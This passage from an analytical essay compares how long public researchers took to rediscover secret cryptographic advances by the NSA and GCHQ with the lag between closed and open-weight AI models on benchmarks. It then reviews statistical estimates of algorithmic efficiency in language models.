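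The delay is easier to date in a later case, in which the NSA repaired a hash function. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. The US government published an NSA design, now called SHA-0, in 1993. In April 1994 it announced a correction, which added a one-bit rotation, but the NSA did not explain what was wrong. In August 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a way to find collisions in SHA-0 in about 2^61 steps. The obvious method takes 2^80, or roughly 500,000 times as many. Their attack did not work on the corrected version.

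If Chabaud and Joux found the same flaw as the NSA, the lag was a little over four years. The agency's lead in this area cannot have been very large, though, because its experts did not find the flaw until after they had released the design.

The evidence from Skipjack is more ambiguous. The NSA designed this cipher in the 1980s and used it in the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government recover the key. It declassified the design on 24 June 1998. Biham, Shamir and colleagues circulated their first observations the next day, and within months Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir had an attack that worked on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, but not on the full cipher. They looked for differences that could never occur and ruled out every key that would have produced one. The NSA may have known the technique and used just enough rounds to resist it, which would imply a lead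 of roughly a decade, or its designers may have been lucky.

The most recent clue comes from Flame, spyware that security researchers found in 2012. It had infected computers in the Middle East, and newspapers attributed it to the United States and Israel. Its makers had disguised it as a Microsoft update by using a collision in MD5, an older hash function, to forge a certificate. In June 2012 the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens reconstructed the method from the certificate and found that nobody had published it. The certificate dated from February 2010, so Flame's makers had the method at least 2.3 years before he reconstructed it. However, academic researchers had already shown publicly in 2008 that MD5 collisions could be used to forge certificates, though they used a different kind of collision.

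### The lags together

| Discovery | Known in secret by | Public discovery | Lag | Official disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years | After 28 years |
| Encryption with two primes (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | After 24 years |
| Key exchange using powers | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2.8 years at most | After 24 years |
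| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | After 20 years |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | April 1994 | August 1998 | 4.3 years | None |
| Flame's MD5 collision | February 2010 | June 2012 | At least 2.3 years | None |
| Attack on 31 rounds of Skipjack | 1980s, if at all | 1998 | Unknown | None |
| Linear cryptanalysis | Unknown | 1993 | Unknown | None |
| Knapsack encryption | Not found at GCHQ | 1977 | Public first | – |
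| Digital signatures | Not found at GCHQ | 1976 | Public first | – |

Knapsack encryption is another type of public-key system. It is based on a puzzle about packing a set of weights, and it turned out to be weak. A digital signature lets anyone check who sent a message.

The six lags with dates range from 2.3 to 16 years, with a median of 3.9 years. The mean is higher, at 5.9 years, because differential cryptanalysis took much longer than the rest. The median would stay the same if Williamson's lead were only three months.

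Six cases are too few to estimate a distribution, and they aren't all independent, since three came from one small group at GCHQ. The dates come from surviving documents or products, so the secret knowledge may be older. The table also can include only secrets that somebody has since revealed or rediscovered. If six more discoveries have stayed hidden for over 30 years, the median of all twelve is at least 23 years instead of 3.9.

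Such discoveries may well exist. Schneier (2025), in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"*, noted that the NSA had released this internal history with many passages still blacked out, 38 years after the period it covers. But the agency also withholds things that outsiders know. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that the intact index lists Alan Turing and TUNNY, a German cipher machine of the Second World War, among the topics of a completely blacked-out page. Historians have described in detail how the British broke TUNNY.

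### How far ahead is the NSA?

All six dated lags between secret discovery and public rediscovery are shorter than 20 years, although people often claim that the NSA is 20 to 30 years ahead of public cryptography. The claim may have arisen because people counted from the discoveries to the official disclosures, which came 20 to 28 years later, instead of to the earlier public rediscoveries.

The strongest case for a long lead is differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA may have known about before IBM did. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Farquhar (2008) recalled an Australian intelligence officer telling him that the NSA had been aware of it in about 1965. The officer cited a public statement by the cryptographer Gus Simmons, but Farquhar could not find it. If the claim is true, the public lag was 25 years, but IBM needed at most nine. IBM had a strong team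 and a cipher to design, and it followed the NSA much more closely than universities did.

Farquhar was replying to the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who had started the discussion on a mailing list in May 2008. Blaze (2008) thought the evidence was mixed. The strength of DES and Skipjack suggested that the NSA had sophisticated tools that civilians were only beginning to match, while the mistakes in SHA and Clipper suggested that it was not much better than anyone else. He had also found a partly censored NSA paper from 1989 that gave arguments for and against sharing cryptographic technology with other countries. Both sides accepted that public expertise was growing fast. The case against sharing was based less on better mathematics than on outsiders' slowness in putting good theory into practice. Blaze concluded that academic cryptographers had probably become serious competitors, and that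 the NSA's large advantages were in areas like recovering unknown radio signals, which few civilians study.

Other participants offered hints of a longer lead. Leichter (2008) described a specialist in algebraic geometry who left a university for the NSA in about 1975. That field includes the study of elliptic curves, which two mathematicians first proposed for public cryptography in 1985. If the agency hired him to work on elliptic-curve cryptography, it was about ten years ahead. Nobody in the discussion knew what he worked on, and Blaze replied that the NSA also needs mathematicians for signal processing, databases and error-correcting codes. Syreeni (2008) added that algebraic geometry was less remote from practical problems than it sounded.

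Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, estimated at a conference in 2010 that the agency was ahead by "a small handful of years, on average" (Waters, 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). He also said that the NSA had been losing ground for 20 years (IT World Canada, *Former NSA tech chief*). He recalled that the gap had been huge in the 1980s, but said the two sides were now "very close together" (Pickens, *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*).

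Shamir, who sat on the same panel, doubted that the NSA had ever led in public-key cryptography. He had looked through hundreds of titles from the agency's technical journals, some of them recently declassified, and found no significant research on it. Snow answered that people who invent things in parallel don't always use the same words. A search for "public key" would indeed have missed the work of Ellis, Cocks and Williamson too. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director from 1977, claimed that the agency itself discovered the method in the early 1970s, but no document has confirmed this. Campbell suggests that Inman may have been thinking of the British work.

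A few years is therefore a better estimate of the agency's lead since about 1990 than 20 to 30 years, though the lead could be much longer on particular problems. The agency also reads everything that academics publish but doesn't publish its own work, an advantage that Snow described as cheating.

Even a lead in mathematics may not let an agency read encrypted messages. Schneier wrote in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* (2013) that the NSA very probably had techniques unknown to academics. He estimated that nobody could then try every 80-bit key, and modern ciphers used keys of at least 128 bits, so a secret attack would have to save at least 48 bits of work to be useful. The best public attack on DES saved 17 bits and required 70 terabytes of text. He thought a breakthrough against public-key systems was more likely, because no theory limits how good such attacks can become.

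### Why rediscovery took so long, and then sped up

The agencies saw secrecy as part of their job. Ellis wrote that most scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptography is most valuable when opponents know least about it. The secrecy rules worked well on employees and on IBM, but much less well on academics. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society to warn that publishing cryptography research might break arms-export law, according to Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets*. Hellman took legal advice and presented his students' papers that October anyway. Inman tried and failed to get a law restricting publication, then settled for a voluntary system, in which authors sent papers to the NSA for review, that lasted about a decade.

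The agency had a chance to block a grant that later supported Rivest's work on RSA. It reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation, a government body that funds research, and approved this one. According to an internal history, the proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat". If they had blocked the grant, the public rediscovery of Cocks's method might have taken longer, although by then other people were also looking for a practical scheme.

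The shortage of outside researchers probably did more than the rules to keep discoveries secret. Hellman told the 2010 panel that his colleagues had all called cryptography a waste of time. They thought the NSA had decades of work and a massive budget behind it, and would classify anything new he found. With so few people looking, a discovery could stay secret with little effort to protect it.

GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof that public-key encryption was possible to Cocks's practical method, while researchers working in the open took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper on the idea to RSA. Ellis admitted that his number theory was weak and that he had to leave the search for a method to others. Few people in his small organization could know of the problem, whereas Diffie and Hellman could put it to every mathematician who read their paper.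 One rough comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that open research was faster once it had a clear question.

GCHQ also did not see how valuable its discovery was. In August 1976 Williamson wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove that his method was secure. He estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Campbell points out that an academic could have asked specialists anywhere for help, but Williamson could not. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that armies needed the idea less, since soldiers receive keys through a chain of command and seldom have to talk securely to strangers. *Computer Security and Cryptography*, a textbook, notes that digital signatures for online commerce were an unlikely subject for GCHQ.

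Ellis's own account complicates this, because he began with the armed forces' problem of distributing keys. The need existed, but the method was slow and unproven, and GCHQ had working alternatives. Schneier reports that the first military device to use public-key cryptography appeared only in the 1980s, long after academics had explained how to do it. GCHQ discovered the method several years before academics did but, as far as the record shows, did not put it to use any earlier.

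Open research then grew quickly. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. In a 1979 article for an internal NSA journal, the mathematician Robert Kibler predicted that the agency's advantage would "certainly be eroded" as others discovered and spread ideas it had thought were its own. In the 1990s outsiders took about four years to find the flaw in SHA-0, and they had a nearly complete attack on Skipjack within months of seeing it.

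### Weaknesses found with AI in 2026

Artificial intelligence has since made it easier to find cryptographic weaknesses. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard that would resist quantum computers. They reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model took about 60 hours, and it also sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used modern cipher. Neither result threatened a system in use.

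An attack like the one on HAWK spreads easily because other people can check it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, explains that anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. Williamson had no such test for his key exchange, since no experiment can show that a cipher is secure. The AES result is harder to check than the HAWK attack because it is a smaller speedup, which nobody can confirm just by running the attack.

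Anthropic published the HAWK attack, but it restricted later findings. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in a public warning on 2 December. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new standards for resisting quantum computers.

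OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that they have also withheld the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate statement on the same day the NSA wrote of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

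The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the cryptography research itself and then confine it to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Faisal (*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). VandeHei (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026) wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Barrett (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed that it was slowing AI.

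Outsiders can't calculate a lag for these findings without their dates. But two rival companies separately found weaknesses within what they called "recent months". If they found the same weaknesses, the nearest follower's lag was far shorter than the three to six years outsiders took to rediscover GCHQ's work. The statement gives no details, so they may have found different ones.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories, and that a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar ones. She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption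 products, but the GCHQ case supports her argument because outsiders found everything important in it without any leak. The best counterexample is differential cryptanalysis, which stayed secret for 16 years, though few outsiders were looking then and none had an AI model to help.

A short delay can be enough if people use it to replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, so the method must stay secret for about seven months to protect them. Organizations that take longer to switch need it to stay secret for longer. Switching does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, which will become readable whenever the method becomes public.

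## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed AI models

AI companies seldom confirm when they made their secret discoveries, as GCHQ and IBM eventually did, so outsiders have to date what a company's models can do rather than what its researchers know. The leaders in these comparisons are closed models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let people use but not download. The followers are open-weight models, and most of the best ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

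### How researchers calculate the lag

Researchers first put all the models on one scale, usually by combining their results on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They then calculate an open model's backward-looking gap, counting from the date a closed model first reached the same score.

Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on a scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models have been tested on different benchmarks, so a plain average would favor those tested on easier ones. Epoch therefore estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025).

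The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since then. At that rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress by the leaders. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results arrive, so scores are comparable only within one edition of the index. For example, OpenAI's o3 had 144 points in the October 2025 edition and 147 in the May 2026 edition.

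For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

Epoch's main estimates use a looser rule. Epoch redraws the benchmark data at random many times, recalculates the scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the draws. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December 2025, its gap would be 2.4 months instead of five. The gap would then be measured from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic released better models.

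Estimates also differ in when they measure the gap. It is shortest on the day an open model comes out, then grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. If that takes three months, the average gap is about six weeks longer than the gap on release day. Epoch's May 2026 estimate averages the gap over every day, while yaroslavvb measures each gap on the day of release.

### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

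Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, which cover general capability and some narrower skills.

| Published | What Epoch measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
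| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The rise from 3.5 to 4 months does not show that open models are falling further behind, because Epoch AI's earlier figure had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and used a different averaging method. The lag also varies widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

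The May estimate of four months also depends heavily on the looser rule. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, the leaders need almost seven months to gain 8 points.

In the furniture test, models look at 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If it rose steadily, a lag of seven months corresponds to about 36 percentage points, so a fairly short lag can mean a large gap in ability. The cyber estimate, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

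yaroslavvb used a different scale, the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Of 324 open models, 23 had beaten every earlier open model when they came out. Their gaps ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, and the latest, GLM-5.2 in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind.

In the same month, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking gaps on this index and found that they would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The doubt was justified, because on 3 December *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

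### Whether open models are catching up faster

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests. The first era's tests included school mathematics and short programs, while the latest era's cover long tasks in software engineering and research. They set the best result in each era to 100, averaged the tests with equal weight, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model.

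| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |

The lag between closed and open models roughly halves with each era, but this pattern rests on only three cases and depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. In the first era, DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o about 7.5 months after GPT-4o's release. In the third, GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Measured with those two pairs, the lag has fallen by only a fifth.

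Followers also had less ground to make up in the second era, when the first open contender started 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 in the first. Cloutier and colleagues plausibly attribute this cycle to a leader pulling ahead with a new kind of model and the others then working out what it did. But a shorter catch-up time could mean followers work faster or the leader's jump was smaller.

The very long leads of the GPT-4 period seem to be over. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. GPT-4's nearest rivals therefore took about a year to catch up, and open models took only about two months longer. Most of the open models' lag behind GPT-4 was a delay that well-funded closed competitors also faced.

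### How the choice of tests changes the lag

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as closed models that were only two months old.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

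p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

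This difference comes from a few of the benchmarks. On three sets of high-school competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate software into another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A scale that gives more weight to mathematics would produce a much shorter lag, because both models score too close to the maximum for those tests to separate them.

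*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that the gap between open and closed models also depends on task length. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models were further behind on the long attacks than on the short tasks, though AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks.

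The table shows how far two open models lag on five sets of tests. The CAISI figure for GLM-5.2 comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2.

| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own choice | About 2 months | 2 months or less, on coding |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
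| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Over 7 months | Nearly 7 months |
| Combined benchmarks (CAISI) | About 8 months | 6 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore two to eight months behind. GLM-5.2 had a longer lag than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index but a shorter one on CAISI's benchmarks.

Estimates of the lag for older models vary just as much. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, about 7.5 months behind on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, and 3.5 months behind by Epoch's October 2025 scores. The Artificial Analysis index is built around today's hardest benchmarks. Models from 2023 and 2024 all score low on these, so small differences in their scores can change the estimated lag by months.

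Open models may not lag closed ones at all on some skills. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models at exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Those models took full control on 20 of the flaws, on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

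### Looking forward instead of backward

These gaps are all backward-looking, but a defender who wants to know when open models will have today's best cyber capabilities needs the forward-looking gap.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubles every 5.5 months for the leading closed models and every 3.9 months for open models. In 4.4 months, the closed leaders' task length grows by a factor of 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74. At their own pace, open models need 3.9 × log₂(1.74), or about 3.1 months, to grow by the same factor and reach the leaders' current level.

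The forward-looking gap is shorter here because the open models were improving faster, but that may not last. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026. Three months after that jump, Kimi K3 still reached only step 17 on average in the simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models.

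### Biases that shorten or lengthen the lag

Benchmarks can compare only models that evaluators can test. Epoch points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so the true leader may be ahead of the best public model. Released models are also older than their release dates suggest. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for a more recent Anthropic model. Followers also take time to release their models, so the error in the measured lag is the difference between the two delays. If the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the measured lag is three months too short.

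Training towards benchmarks shortens the measured lag too. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Developers of both open and closed models can do this, but Epoch cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers train towards benchmarks more. CAISI's results fit this explanation. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which is private, they scored 42% and 60%.

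Training towards public tests may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of cyber challenges that DeepSeek had left out of its report, and developers can make a model look better by choosing which results to publish. Private tests may also be harder or involve different skills, which would widen the gap even if nobody had trained towards the public ones.

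Other errors make the lag look too long. When Epoch published its October 2025 estimate, some of the newest open models did not have enough results for a score, so the gap at that time probably looked larger than it was. AISI did little to tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Set-up also affected GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, which were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI did not use the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

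When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so an open model may be closer in capability to what the public could already use than to what the leading company has.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects more generally that CAISI and Epoch both test coding with simple standard tools and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside particular coding programs. These tests probably understate what both open and closed models can do, and the effect on the lag is unclear. If closed models gain more from their own programs, the real lag is longer than the measured one. The experience of Cloutier and colleagues hints at this, since they still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

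The errors that make the lag look shorter are probably larger than those that make it look longer. Release delays can amount to months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag rose from two months to eight when CAISI replaced the developer's tests with its own. An average of three to four months is therefore more likely to understate the lag in general capability than to overstate it.

### Capability and know-how

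Even a perfect measurement would give the matching lag for capability, not the knowledge lag, because a model's capability depends on computing power and training data as well as know-how. Similarly, the speed of a phone chip depends on both its design and the factory that made it.

A follower with less computing power will take longer to match the leader even if it knows everything the leader knows. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computation to train V4 Pro as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. CAISI found the two models about equally capable. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek needed more efficient methods to reach that level than OpenAI had used eight months earlier. It may have known OpenAI's original methods well before it released V4 Pro, in which case the benchmark lag would be longer than the lag in know-how. Poorer access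 to training data would also lengthen the benchmark lag relative to the lag in know-how.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can make the benchmark lag shorter than the lag in know-how. A follower can use it to copy some of what the leader's model does without learning how the leader built that model, and may then struggle to improve on it. Distillation could also explain part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency, since the estimate of its training computation leaves out the computation that OpenAI or anyone else used to develop a model DeepSeek may have copied.

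Releasing a model's weights also doesn't reveal everything needed to train it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. The companies that make open models are the ones a few months behind the leaders, and they are private companies with secrets of their own. The public can use their models almost as soon as they can. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.6 gets roughly the capability the leaders had in autumn 2025, but would still have to work out how to train such a model.

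## Statistical estimates of private and shared algorithmic efficiency

Benchmark lags reflect differences in both know-how and computing power, and statistical studies try to separate the two. They estimate how much computation a model of a given quality should have needed, and treat using less as evidence of better methods. One study also estimates how far individual companies differ from the general trend.

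### Efficiency at a fixed level of performance

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image-recognition networks and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best needed only a 44th as many operations as AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Such figures depend on details of the starting point. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting only those 62 would have cut the efficiency gain from 44 times to 30.

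*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The formula predicts how well a model guesses text from its number of parameters, the amount of text it trained on, and its date. A later model performs as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has, and these larger amounts are called its effective parameters and effective text. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so the growth rates of the two effective amounts add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The paper estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

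The formula assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any one time, so it can't measure how far a follower is behind. Ho acknowledged in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this assumption is clearly false. He cited Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho still raised his own best guess to a tenfold efficiency gain each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, partly because it now covered the later stages of training that produce reasoning models.

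### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the techniques behind these gains. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and LSTMs, the older type that transformers replaced. They removed improvements to see how much computation each had saved. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for techniques the team had not tested brought the total to about 76 times, compared with the 22,000 times implied by the earlier study by Ho and colleagues.

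Scale could explain most of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at a modest level of performance but 29 times at a better one, which takes more computation to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the computation that notable models used in 2023:

- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers gives a gain of 352 times.
- A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, gives 3.7 times.
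- The remaining techniques give about 2.6 times.

The product is about 3,400, and the first two items make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. However, the extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, while the 2023 figure is for about 10^22. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so the transformer's real advantage may be smaller.

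If efficiency gains do depend on scale, a company could adopt the transformer once, then only buy more computers, and still seem to become more efficient every year. Its rivals would have no new technique to learn. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern models rises 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not rise when compared with ordinary transformers. A follower with a small budget might also know everything the leader knows but get less out of it, so lower measured efficiency does not necessarily mean that the follower knows less.

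### Better algorithms or better data

Researchers often call any gains that computation does not explain "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this is misleading, because much of these gains comes from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, again much less than the product of the separate gains. Data may matter less for large models, which can train on a good deal of low-quality text without much harm.

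Distillation also complicates the count, because researchers usually include only the small model's training computation and leave out that of the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 38 benchmarks on one scale to estimate efficiency gains. It excluded distilled models because of this undercounting, and found a gain of about six times a year. The range was 1 to 50, mainly because estimates of how much capability extra computation adds differed widely across three families of Meta's models.

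MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computation that any model had yet needed to reach each level of capability, a measure closer to a follower's position. The median gain across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was 60-fold.

| Study | What it compared | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at one accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
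| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction of text | 2012–2023 | Nearly 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known techniques, extrapolated to large models | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks, no distilled models | Up to 2025 | 6 times |
| MIRI | Least computation for each capability level | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

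Insiders' figures fall within this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, but it warns that similar rates can describe quite different things.

### Separating one company's methods from everyone's

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of the efficiency belongs to particular companies. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They calculated each model's training computation, c, as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text it trained on. Then they fitted this equation:

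ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(c) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing. The left side is its log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where extra points are harder to gain. The period term has one value for each of three release periods, each nine months to a year long, so it captures shared progress. The developer term is the same for all of a company's models, and the model term is what remains.

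Ten times as much computation adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Any other effect can therefore be expressed as the extra computation that would have done the same:

compute multiplier = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)

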